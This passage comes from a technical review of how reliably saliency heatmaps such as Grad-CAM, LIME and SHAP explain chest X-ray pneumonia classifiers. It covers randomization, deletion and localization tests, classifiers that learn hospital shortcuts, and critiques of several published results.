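The tests used everyday photographs and small images of clothing and handwritten digits. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation. Their heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. On a chest film, such a program would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a reader could easily mistake those outlines for evidence that the classifier had used the anatomy.

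Integrated gradients, the method that expected gradients extends, still produced heatmaps with a recognizable bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The correlation with the original heatmaps stayed high when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to zero almost at once when they included them. Like expected gradients, the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so the outlines of the image appear in the heatmap regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or LIME, but a SHAP heatmap made with expected gradients could show a patient's ribs for the same reason if it leaves out the signs.

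Grad-CAM passed, but that result depends on the measure used. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and gives 1 for identical ones. By that measure, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the weight test on chest radiographs. When they randomized only the last layer, the average rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps over 200 films was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the vision transformer. A low correlation is almost inevitable for DenseNet-121, because its map is a sum of feature maps multiplied by that layer's weights, and random weights give a random mixture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.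 Failing it is therefore strong evidence against a method, but passing it rules out only the worst heatmaps.

### Retraining on pneumonia films

Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied this test and others to radiology in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2021, with "Trustworthiness" replacing "(Un)Trustworthiness" in the title. The researchers used 14,863 radiographs from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia collection, in which experts had drawn boxes around possible pneumonia, and 10,675 from a collection on pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung. They compared eight heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients but not LIME or SHAP.

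They set four criteria. The first was overlap with the areas experts had marked, which concerns localization more than faithfulness. The second was sensitivity to random weights. To pass, a heatmap from the fully randomized network had to be less similar to the original than the heatmaps of two randomly chosen films are to each other. The third was repeatability, the similarity between heatmaps from two networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights. The fourth was reproducibility, the similarity between heatmaps from two different designs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. For the last two, the lower pass mark was an SSIM of 0.5, and the higher was the similarity between two networks trained to outline or box the disease directly.

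All eight methods failed at least one criterion. The table shows three of the methods, with the lower pass mark for the last two columns. XRAI builds on integrated gradients and highlights whole regions.

| Method and films | Random weights | Same design, retrained | Different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, pneumonia | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Grad-CAM, pneumothorax | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, pneumonia | Fail | Fail | Fail |
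| Integrated gradients, pneumothorax | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI, pneumonia | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI, pneumothorax | Fail | Pass | Fail |

XRAI was the most repeatable method on the pneumonia films, with an SSIM of 0.836, higher than the 0.802 for networks trained to draw boxes. But its heatmaps did not change enough when the network's weights were randomized. A method that did not use the network at all would produce the same heatmap every time and score a perfect 1 for repeatability, so a high score is meaningful only if the method also passes this randomization test.

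A low score is also ambiguous, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different evidence, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the explanations need not match, but they consider some stability desirable. Stability matters to a hospital because an update with the same accuracy may give the same patient a different heatmap. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports a similar problem on radiographs from CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford. Its networks differed between runs only in their random starting weights, but the overlap between their heatmaps and experts' markings varied substantially.

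Test results also vary between studies. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test on photographs but passed it on both of Arun and colleagues' collections. The pass mark may explain this, because chest films all have much the same layout. Heatmaps of two different patients may already look alike, so a heatmap doesn't have to change much to fall below that level of similarity. XRAI failed on chest films, but Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, found it passed their sensitivity test on films of bones and joints. No method met all four of their criteria either. A developer therefore can't cite a published pass for Grad-CAM as evidence about a new pneumonia classifier and has to run the test again.

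### Changing the score without changing the picture

Doctors will never use a randomized network. They need the heatmap to change when a working network's prediction changes. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested this on CheXpert radiographs with seven methods, including Grad-CAM but again not LIME or SHAP. Their networks were trained to detect five findings, including consolidation but not pneumonia.

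In the first experiment, an optimization program searched for tiny pixel changes that would reverse the prediction but leave the heatmap as it was. The area under the curve fell from 0.88 to 0.05 or less, meaning that the networks now almost always scored a film without the disease higher than a film with it. The Grad-CAM maps kept an average structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals of 0.86 on one network and 0.76 on the other. On one film, the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, dropped from 67.1% to 2% while the heatmaps stayed similar.

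In the second experiment, the program instead kept the predictions steady and pulled the heatmap towards a square in the top right corner of the film. The area under the curve stayed at 0.88, but the Grad-CAM maps' SSIM with the originals fell to 0.32 and their similarity to the square rose to 0.65. Maps from the other six methods moved even closer to the square, with similarities of 0.74 to 0.94.

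Zhang and colleagues summarize each experiment with a prediction-saliency correlation, which compares how much the prediction changes with how much the heatmap changes. It would be 1 if the two always moved together. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.25 for both networks in the first experiment, and 0.04 and 0.13 in the second.

The insensitivity found in the first experiment looks odd for DenseNet-121, because the total of its full class activation map rises and falls with the raw score. When the predicted probability falls from 67.1% to 2%, the raw score falls from 0.71 to −3.89, so the total of the map must fall too. But Grad-CAM blanks the negative cells and rescales the colours, and both steps can hide the loss, so part of the insensitivity may come from how it displays the evidence.

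The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without access to its internals. They fed it altered X-rays that had fooled their own networks. Its average area under the curve fell by 8.6%, while its heatmaps kept a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.88.

Two radiologists then looked at 270 pairs of films, each an original and an altered copy, and tried to pick out the copy. One was right 63 times and the other 121 times, while guessing would give about 135 correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to see and suggest that experience helps, since the better reader had 15 years of experience and the other had two. But a score of 63 is too low to be bad luck. Unless that reader left many pairs unanswered, he could probably see a difference and mistook the original for the copy.

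The experiments show how far pixel changes designed to deceive can make a prediction and its heatmap diverge. They do not show how often the two diverge on ordinary hospital radiographs, which contain no such changes.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

A deletion test checks the heatmap against the classifier's score. It covers the pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the score after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall early. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise early.

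For example, for the two-region film from the previous section, the classifier gave 0.9 with both regions present, 0.5 with only A, 0.2 with only B and 0.1 with neither.

| Ranking in the heatmap | Scores during deletion | Scores during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| B first | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 |

Both tests depend only on the order in which a heatmap ranks the regions, and a heatmap that ranks region A first does better on both. LIME and SHAP both rank A first, so they get the same result even though they gave A different values.

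Deletion tests can also give an accurate heatmap a poor score. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and either side is enough for a score near 1, painting over one side will barely lower the classifier's score, even though the classifier was using that side. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, as it does for LIME. A developer can allow for some of this by also deleting the same number of randomly chosen pixels and comparing the two curves.

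There is little good evidence of this kind for pneumonia classifiers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used a related test on brain scans. The test measures how well a network classifies an image using only the information that the heatmap marks as important. The best method scored 0.084 and Grad-CAM scored close to zero. Even the best score is so low that the test may be unsuitable for these images.

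### Three methods, one prediction

If Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all showed what the classifier used, their heatmaps for the same prediction should be broadly similar. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on findings that their networks had flagged, using up to 500 radiographs from each of three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. They calculated each heatmap's enrichment, which is the share of the attribution that falls on the chest area divided by the share of the image that area occupies. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1.

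Which method agreed least with the other two depended on the network. For DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well on which films had high enrichment, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.79 depending on the hospital, while LIME agreed weakly with both (0.06 to 0.45). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.51 to 0.62), and Grad-CAM agreed weakly with both (0.08 to 0.22).

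These figures may make the methods look better than they are. Two heatmaps can have the same enrichment even when one highlights the left lung and the other the right, because both lungs are in the chest area. A cell-by-cell comparison of the heatmaps would show how often this happens, but Chapagai and colleagues do not report one.

When the three heatmaps disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong, and each could be correct by its own definition because the methods define importance differently. Agreement is also weak evidence, since Zhang and colleagues found that several methods can give consistent pictures that are all unfaithful to the prediction. A developer who makes all three heatmaps and shows doctors the one that looks most sensible is selecting for plausibility rather than faithfulness to the classifier.

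### Recognizing the hospital

The tests described so far evaluate the heatmap. A separate danger is that the classifier relies on a shortcut, which developers often hope to detect with heatmaps.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on films from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH films. A network could therefore score well by identifying which hospital a film came from. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an area under the curve of 0.861. The network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana University, which supplied no training data.

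Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Its heatmaps, averaged over many films, were especially strong in the corners. On single films, they highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Because these heatmaps explained the network that identified hospitals, they showed that the token was available as a clue, not that a pneumonia classifier used it, although the result is often described that way. The evidence that pneumonia networks exploited the difference between hospitals came from the drop in performance at Indiana and from an experiment in which the researchers made pneumonia artificially more common at one hospital. Training on the more lopsided set raised performance on films from the training hospitals but brought no such gain at Indiana.

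In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar fault in networks that detect COVID-19. Developers had often taken films with COVID-19 from one collection and films without it from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. The networks did very well on films from those collections but much worse on films from elsewhere.

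Here the heatmaps did explain the disease classifier. They highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the letters marking the patient's left or right side, the edges of the film and the position of the shoulders. Since a warm colour on a letter doesn't prove that the letter changed the prediction, the researchers trained a generative network to turn films with COVID-19 into films without it, and the reverse, and looked at what it altered. Such counterfactual images can reveal a change in overall brightness or texture that a heatmap cannot show. The researchers also edited suspicious features in the films and measured the effect on the classifier's score. They warn that a test at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut too, because the same shortcut may work there.

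*RoentMod* makes this kind of editing a routine check. It adds a synthetic disease to a real radiograph with no abnormal findings and records how the classifier's scores change for every condition, including those it did not add. If adding fluid around the lung also raises the pneumonia score, the classifier may be treating the fluid as a sign of pneumonia. This is a likely source of false positives, and a heatmap highlighting the fluid would look plausible because the fluid is inside the chest. *RoentMod* uses heatmaps only afterwards, to check whether the added disease drove the change.

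### Must the colour stay inside the lungs?

A common response to shortcuts is to distrust any heatmap that highlights areas outside the lungs. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* treats a classifier as having learned spurious features if it relies mainly on pixels outside the lungs. Some developers go further and train the network to produce heatmaps that highlight only the lungs.

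Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether this reasoning holds. They used images on which an expert had outlined the relevant area, and they trained networks in several ways to ignore everything outside it. A misleading feature predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. Several methods improved performance on the test data, but the networks whose heatmaps had moved furthest into the outlined area did not consistently improve the most. A correctly placed heatmap was neither necessary for good performance on new data nor a reliable sign of it.

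One explanation is that some shortcuts aren't tied to one place in the image. Arun and colleagues mention that small lung volumes and the look of a film from a portable X-ray machine suggest a patient in a hospital bed, who is more likely to have pneumonia. A classifier can pick up the contrast of a portable film from any patch of lung, so restricting it to the lungs removes the metal token but not this clue. Readers can also make the opposite error and mistake disease for a shortcut, since a highlighted Grad-CAM cell just outside the lung may reflect disease inside it.

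*An Interpretable Chest X-ray Classification Framework Using Prototype Memory and Counterfactual Consistency* offers some evidence on the other side. It presents a network trained to keep its heatmaps within plausible areas of the lungs, reports better-calibrated probabilities on blurred, noisy and cropped films, and attributes this to the restriction. But the network also has a memory of typical cases and a training step based on counterfactual images, and either could have produced the gain. The films were also degraded artificially, which is a milder test than a new hospital with different machines and patients. The restriction may still help sometimes, but Viviano and colleagues' result means that a developer can't use the tidier heatmap as proof that it has.

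### Fifty training films

Shortcuts are a particular risk when a network has few films to learn from. In *Hallucinating Health*, Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026) studied this using the Guangzhou children's radiographs. They trained a ResNet-50 network on 1,000, 500, 200, 100 and 50 films and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient version of SHAP. They call an explanation "hallucinated" if it highlights something unrelated to the disease, such as the film's border, and the classifier's confidence is above 0.95.

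The definition combines two faults, an unfaithful heatmap and a flawed network. If the network relied on the border, a heatmap that highlights the border is faithful, and the problem lies in the network. The paper acknowledges that a method may faithfully explain bad reasoning, but its name for the problem still implies that the heatmap is at fault. The paper also doesn't count how many heatmaps met the definition.

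Its main measurement is a deletion test, which masks the highlighted areas and records how far the network's confidence falls. A larger drop should mean a more faithful heatmap.

| Training films | Grad-CAM score | SHAP score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0064 | −0.0029 | 0.9922 |
| 100 | 0.0269 | −0.0021 | 0.9976 |
| 200 | 0.0028 | −0.0009 | 0.9991 |
| 500 | 0.0002 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |
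| 1,000 | 0.0003 | −0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that faithfulness degrades critically when training data are scarce. Their Grad-CAM scores suggest the opposite, since the two smallest training sets did better than the largest. The SHAP scores do rise with more data, but they start just below zero and end even closer to it.

They attribute the near-zero scores at 1,000 films to saturation, and some arithmetic supports this. A confidence of 0.9999 corresponds to a raw score of about 9.2. If masking halves that score, the confidence is still 0.990, a drop of only 0.01. At 50 films, the average confidence of 0.9922 corresponds to a raw score of about 4.8, and halving it lowers the confidence to 0.918, a drop of 0.07. Halving the raw score therefore lowers the confidence more than seven times as much for the network with less training, so the scores can't be compared across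 the rows of the table. Measuring the fall in the raw score would have avoided much of this problem.

Some of the comparisons between methods rest on a single film. On one film, masking what Grad-CAM highlighted left the confidence almost flat at 0.24 to 0.25, while LIME's curve varied between 0.20 and 0.29. These starting values are hard to reconcile with an average confidence above 0.99. The pictures are more suggestive. With 50 training films, the Grad-CAM colour spread over the uninformative edges of the image, but with 1,000 it was concentrated in the central lung area. One would expect this if the network had learned more about lungs, but that interpretation rests on plausibility. The study does show that a network trained on 50 films can be 99% confident on average, so high confidence is no reason to trust the explanation.

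### Many films and one film

Heatmaps have been most useful when researchers examined many of them. A bright corner on one film could be an accident of the method, but the corners also stood out when Zech and colleagues averaged heatmaps over many films, which gave them a pattern to investigate. A developer who sees such a pattern can crop the corners, retrain the network and measure the effect.

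Averages over many films can also reveal a change between hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues compared the enrichment of DenseNet-121's flags across hospitals and found that the attribution was less concentrated on the chest than at the NIH for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. Pooling the findings hid this, because each hospital had a different mix of them. For the transformer, attribution became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A developer monitoring these averages could notice that something about the films or patients had changed, but would have to check the predictions against a reference standard to learn whether they had got worse.

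A doctor with one flagged film can't average across many films, and the Grad-CAM picture may not show her whether the flag depended on a marker in the corner. Suppose a classifier flags pneumonia when the raw score is above zero, and on two patients' films the lung contributes 2 and the marker contributes 1. The first film contains no evidence against pneumonia, so its score is 3. The second contains evidence against pneumonia that contributes −2.4, so its score is 0.6. Grad-CAM leaves out negative evidence, so it can show the same picture for both patients, a red lung and a paler corner. Without the marker, the first film would score 2 and still be flagged, while the second would score −0.4 and not be flagged. To find out which kind of film she has, the doctor would need someone to remove the marker and run the classifier again.

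## Do the heatmaps point where radiologists point?

Few hospitals can run experiments on a network, but most can ask a radiologist to outline the disease on an X-ray and measure how much the heatmap overlaps the outline. This localization agreement doesn't show whether the heatmap faithfully shows what the classifier relied on, because a classifier can rely on something other than the disease.

### Overlap, hits and cut-offs

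The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that the heatmap and the radiologist's marking share by the total area that they cover together:

IoU = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between the region the heatmap highlights and the region the radiologist marked. It is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. An IoU of 0 means the regions share no pixels, and 1 means they are identical. If the heatmap highlights 300 pixels, the radiologist marks 200, and 100 pixels are in both, the regions together cover 300 + 200 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25.

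The pointing game considers only the pixel with the highest attribution, counting a hit if it lies inside the marking. The hit rate is the share of cases with a hit. In the example, the result is a hit if the peak is among the 100 shared pixels and a miss if it is among the other 200, though the IoU is 0.25 either way.

A heatmap has a value at every pixel, so someone must choose a cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted. The table shows how an invented heatmap scores against the same 200-pixel marking at five cut-offs:

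| Cut-off (share of the peak value) | Pixels highlighted | Pixels shared with the marking | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 80 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 800 | 180 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 200 | 0.10 |

The heatmap's peak lies inside the marking, so it counts as a hit at any cut-off, but its IoU varies more than threefold with the cut-off. A developer who tries several cut-offs on the test films and reports the best result will overstate the agreement. Choosing the cut-off on separate films avoids this.

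Other measures give different numbers for the same picture. *XBench* (2025) compares seven vision-language models (networks that process images and text together) using the Dice score, IoU and the pointing game. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It gives 0.40 in the first example, where IoU gives 0.25, so a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the heatmap. Some researchers instead calculate the share of all attribution that falls inside the marking, which needs no cut-off.

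*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) is a developer's account of its own model for drafting radiology reports. The developer rejects IoU for this kind of map because a model can use the right region without tracing the border of the disease. This objection is reasonable when each cell of the underlying grid is several centimetres wide. The developer instead reports a hit rate of 90.2% on chest X-rays and calls it a "fidelity score", although hit rate measures only agreement with radiologists.

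### Seven methods and ten findings

In the best-known test of localization agreement on chest X-rays, Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared where heatmaps and radiologists located findings on films from Stanford's CheXpert collection (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, October 2022). According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, they tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They did not test LIME or SHAP. They applied each method to three network designs and trained 30 networks for each combination.

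The test covered ten findings: airspace opacity, atelectasis, consolidation, oedema, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, lung lesions, an enlarged heart, a widened central chest (enlarged cardiomediastinum), and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined the findings to create the reference markings. Three others in Vietnam, with 9, 10 and 18 years of experience, outlined the same findings independently. The benchmark for the heatmaps was how closely these three agreed with the reference, rather than a perfect score. The radiologists knew which findings each film contained, so they only had to locate them.

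Grad-CAM located the findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. On average, the heatmaps' overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the radiologists'. Rajpurkar concluded that the heatmaps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The group released the markings as a public dataset, CheXlocalize. In a later comparison on CheXpert films, Chapagai and colleagues found a hit rate of 0.575 for Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 and 0.888 for radiologists.

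Results differ widely between findings, which an average does not show. A preliminary version of the CheXlocalize analysis, limited to Grad-CAM and 668 films, gives the gaps for individual findings. A minus sign in the table means Grad-CAM did worse than the radiologists.

| Finding | Grad-CAM's IoU relative to radiologists' | Grad-CAM's hit rate relative to radiologists' |
|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | −93.6% | −74.9% |
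| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | −70.0% | −20.1% |
| Pneumothorax | −68.5% | −60.4% |
| Support devices | −67.4% | −72.4% |
| Enlarged heart | −61.4% | −7.1% |
| Consolidation | −41.2% | +21.6% |
| Atelectasis | +18.9% | −59.0% |

For an enlarged heart, the level of agreement depended on the measure. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the heart on 90% of the films that showed the condition, close to the 97% for the radiologists' chosen point. But its IoU was only 0.275, compared with 0.712 for the radiologists, because the highlighted area did not follow the heart's outline. Grad-CAM scored higher only on the hit rate for consolidation and the IoU for atelectasis, and both differences were too small to rule out chance.

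The size of the finding explains part of the pattern. When a finding covered ten percentage points more of the film, Grad-CAM's IoU was about 0.06 higher on average. The radiologists' overlap also rose with size, because the same margin of error lowers IoU more for a small finding. If a highlighted square extends 1 cm too far on every side, its IoU is 0.36 for a lesion 3 cm across and 0.78 for one 15 cm across. Grad-CAM also used a 14 by 14 grid, which is too coarse to trace a small nodule. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in newer systems. In its examples, every model highlighted broad areas of lung when the evidence was a small nodule.

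Grad-CAM also did worse on long or irregularly shaped findings, such as a thin rim of air around the lung, while the radiologists did not clearly do worse on them. When a film had several separate areas of the same disease, Grad-CAM often covered them all with one large patch, so pneumonia in both lungs could produce a single patch that also covers healthy tissue between the affected areas.

Grad-CAM agreed better with the reference when the network was more confident, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. The calculation excluded only the cases where the network correctly reported no finding, which left 2,365. Only 1,534 of these had a finding to outline, so the rest were apparently false positives. A false positive has no reference marking, so its IoU is zero wherever the heatmap falls. Part of the correlation may therefore arise only because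 confident flags are more often right. It gives a doctor little help in judging whether the coloured area for a single confident flag contains disease.

### How well can radiologists agree on pneumonia?

CheXlocalize has no outlines for pneumonia. The closest of its ten findings is consolidation, for which the radiologists' point fell inside the reference marking only 51% of the time, compared with 62% for Grad-CAM's peak. The confidence intervals are wide (36% to 67% and 46% to 77%), so neither is clearly better. The radiologists often disagreed about where consolidation was most evident, even though they already knew that the film showed it.

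Other studies used films on which radiologists had drawn boxes, such as the RSNA pneumonia films in Arun and colleagues' localization test. The VinDr-CXR collection from Hanoi has boxes for many findings, and Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 heatmaps had a hit rate of 0.327 across all of them. Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines but include healthy lung in their corners. An oval opacity fills about 79% of the smallest box around it, so a heatmap that traced it perfectly would have an IoU of about 0.79.

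Radiologists must also agree that pneumonia is present before they can agree on its location. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of films on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each reader made as many pneumonia calls as before but on films chosen at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

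Suppose two radiologists read 100 films and each calls pneumonia on 20. They both call it on 12 films and both rule it out on 72, so they agree on 84%. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, meaning they reached only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The CheXNet experiment puts an upper limit on kappa between radiologists for pneumonia itself. The four radiologists' average F1 score was 0.387, which falls to about 0.37 when the comparisons with the network are removed. Kappa can't be higher than F1 for the same two readers, because F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement. The average kappa was therefore at most about 0.37, and it would be about 0.30 if each radiologist had called pneumonia on a tenth of the films.

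This disagreement limits the score any heatmap can reach. If two radiologists call pneumonia equally often and have an F1 of 0.37, the second sees pneumonia on only 37% of the films that the first marks. A heatmap that reproduced the first radiologist's outlines exactly would have an IoU of zero on the other 63%, where the second radiologist marked nothing. Its average IoU with the second radiologist across those films would be at most 0.37, even if the two drew identical outlines whenever both saw pneumonia.

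Disagreement between radiologists limits the comparison less when they know the patient's history, which the CheXNet readers did not, or when a panel settles the diagnosis first. CheXlocalize largely avoided the problem by telling its radiologists which findings to outline. But a developer who relies on one radiologist's markings cannot tell whether a low score reflects a bad heatmap or a reading that another radiologist would disagree with.

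### A heatmap that ignores the patient

A heatmap can also agree with radiologists without using the patient's image, because some findings usually appear in the same place. The heart is always in roughly the same position, so a fixed heatmap marking the middle of every film would score well for enlarged hearts. Pneumonia varies more in location, but it also has common sites. If 80% of the cases in a test set were in the lower lungs, a fixed heatmap that always hit those and missed the rest would have a hit rate of 80%.

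A 2026 audit from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy and accepted at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI, compared AI heatmaps with this kind of fixed pattern. The team tested three vision-language models with medical training (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med-1.5) and one general-purpose model, LLaVA-1.5. All four generate text about an image, so the results do not transfer directly to a pneumonia classifier with Grad-CAM, but the same test would work there.

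*Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a study that compared models' heatmaps with radiologists' markings from three public datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with the markings, followed by those of MedGemma and two LLaVA models. On typical cases, however, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than simple anatomical templates built from averaged data. The models often highlighted where a disease usually occurs rather than where it was on that film. Only the atypical cases, where the finding was far from the average pattern, showed that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma could locate disease from the image itself.

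Studies should therefore report a template score beside the overall score, and give results for atypical cases separately. In the invented test set above, two models could both score 80%, one by copying the template and the other by locating the pneumonia in four out of five cases, wherever it was. Only the second would help a doctor whose patient has pneumonia in an upper lobe.

The New Indian Express reports that the models in the audit located disease less well when the researchers removed the diagnostic information. Principal investigator Syed Faizan suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap is not independent evidence for the diagnosis and could seem to confirm a false positive for pneumonia.

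Two radiologists in the audit also judged the heatmaps on 124 cases and rated MedGemma's above MAIRA-2's, reversing the order of the overlap scores. The researchers think a broader heatmap may be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to see how far the disease extends. That seems plausible, since IoU penalizes every highlighted pixel outside the marking, even those a radiologist would want to check. However, two radiologists are too few to establish a general preference.

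*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compares MedGemma's attention inside the radiologist's box with its attention inside misplaced boxes. On 637 cases from PadChest, a Spanish collection, the correct boxes contained 3.7% of the model's attention. Boxes shifted to the wrong place contained 4.2%, and random boxes far from the finding contained 5.2%, so the model's attention did not indicate where the disease was.

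The same researchers tested several ways of making heatmaps for vision-language models on CheXlocalize. None put more than 22% of the attribution inside the radiologists' markings. One method's heatmaps peaked inside the marking in 44% to 51% of cases, but at least 80% of the attribution was outside it. Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays did better. Their heatmaps matched the correct markings more closely than shuffled ones on every measure (p < 0.0001). Classifier heatmaps therefore seem to contain some information about where the disease is, although this is a much easier test than matching a radiologist.

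Another way to measure agreement is to have experts grade finished heatmaps. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a network that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. They accepted the location in 54.3% of cases and gave the lowest grade to 26.7%, mostly because the heatmap highlighted pacemaker leads or other hardware. In a separate test on 100 films, the network's urgency levels barely agreed with a radiologist's, with a weighted kappa of 0.14. (Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.) The network could often highlight an acceptable area while classifying urgency poorly. Experts who see the heatmap first may also accept a location that they would not have marked on a film without one.

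### An overlap of 0.81

Some papers report much better agreement than Saporta and colleagues found. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a classifier from Thailand that found 77.9% of lesions on 4,549 films annotated by radiologists, with an average of 0.58 wrong locations per film. The paper counted a lesion as found when the IoU reached 0.5. This result could correspond to an average IoU between about 0.39 and 0.89, and even 0.39 would be higher than Grad-CAM's best result in the preliminary CheXlocalize analysis. But the films and findings differ, so the network may not account for all of the improvement.

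For pneumonia, Ather, Sardar and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCATNet*, report an average IoU of 0.812 between Grad-CAM heatmaps and a radiologist's markings on 300 randomly chosen films. A chest radiologist with 12 years of experience marked the affected areas pixel by pixel without seeing the model's predictions, so the heatmaps could not influence the markings. However, no second radiologist marked the films, so the score cannot be compared with how well two radiologists would agree.

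HybridCATNet's IoU of 0.81 for pneumonia is hard to believe at face value. In the preliminary CheXlocalize analysis, radiologists' best result for any finding was an average IoU of 0.712 with the reference, for enlarged hearts. HybridCATNet's heatmaps would therefore match a radiologist on pneumonia, which has vague borders, better than radiologists matched each other on the heart. For a square opacity 10 cm across, a heatmap that extends only about half a centimetre too far on each side already lowers the IoU to 0.81, and Grad-CAM cells at HybridCATNet's input size are often 5 cm across.

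The other reported figures don't fit easily with 0.812 either. Ather and colleagues found that 86.5% of the highlighted area lay inside the markings (precision) and that the heatmaps covered 88.3% of the marked area (recall). For a single film, these two numbers determine the IoU:

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

This gives 0.78. Averages over many films don't have to follow the formula exactly, because films with very good overlap can raise the average IoU. But precision and recall would have to vary by about 0.16 from film to film to explain the difference, and the reported spreads are only about 0.02. If those spreads describe differences between films, the average precision, recall and IoU are inconsistent with each other.

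Ather and colleagues also give no cut-off for the heatmaps and do not say whether all 300 films showed pneumonia. About half of their full collection was normal. Some software scores IoU as 1 when both the marking and the highlighted area are empty. If half of the 300 films were normal and scored that way, an average IoU of 0.62 on the pneumonia films would produce 0.81 overall. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would need to be ruled out before the result could be compared with CheXlocalize.

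The paper treats the overlap as evidence that the network relied on diseased lung rather than on spurious clues. But all the pneumonia films in its training data came from the Guangzhou children, while about 2,600 of the 4,205 normal films came from the RSNA collection, whose patients are mostly adults. A network could separate many of the films by body size alone, and a heatmap drawn over a child's pneumonia would not show that it had done so.

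Ather and colleagues provide better evidence in another experiment, where the test set contained only children's films, so body size could not separate the groups as easily. The network flagged 24 of the 631 normal films. It should have flagged far more if it had simply learned to associate children with pneumonia.

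## How do clinicians rate the explanations they are shown?

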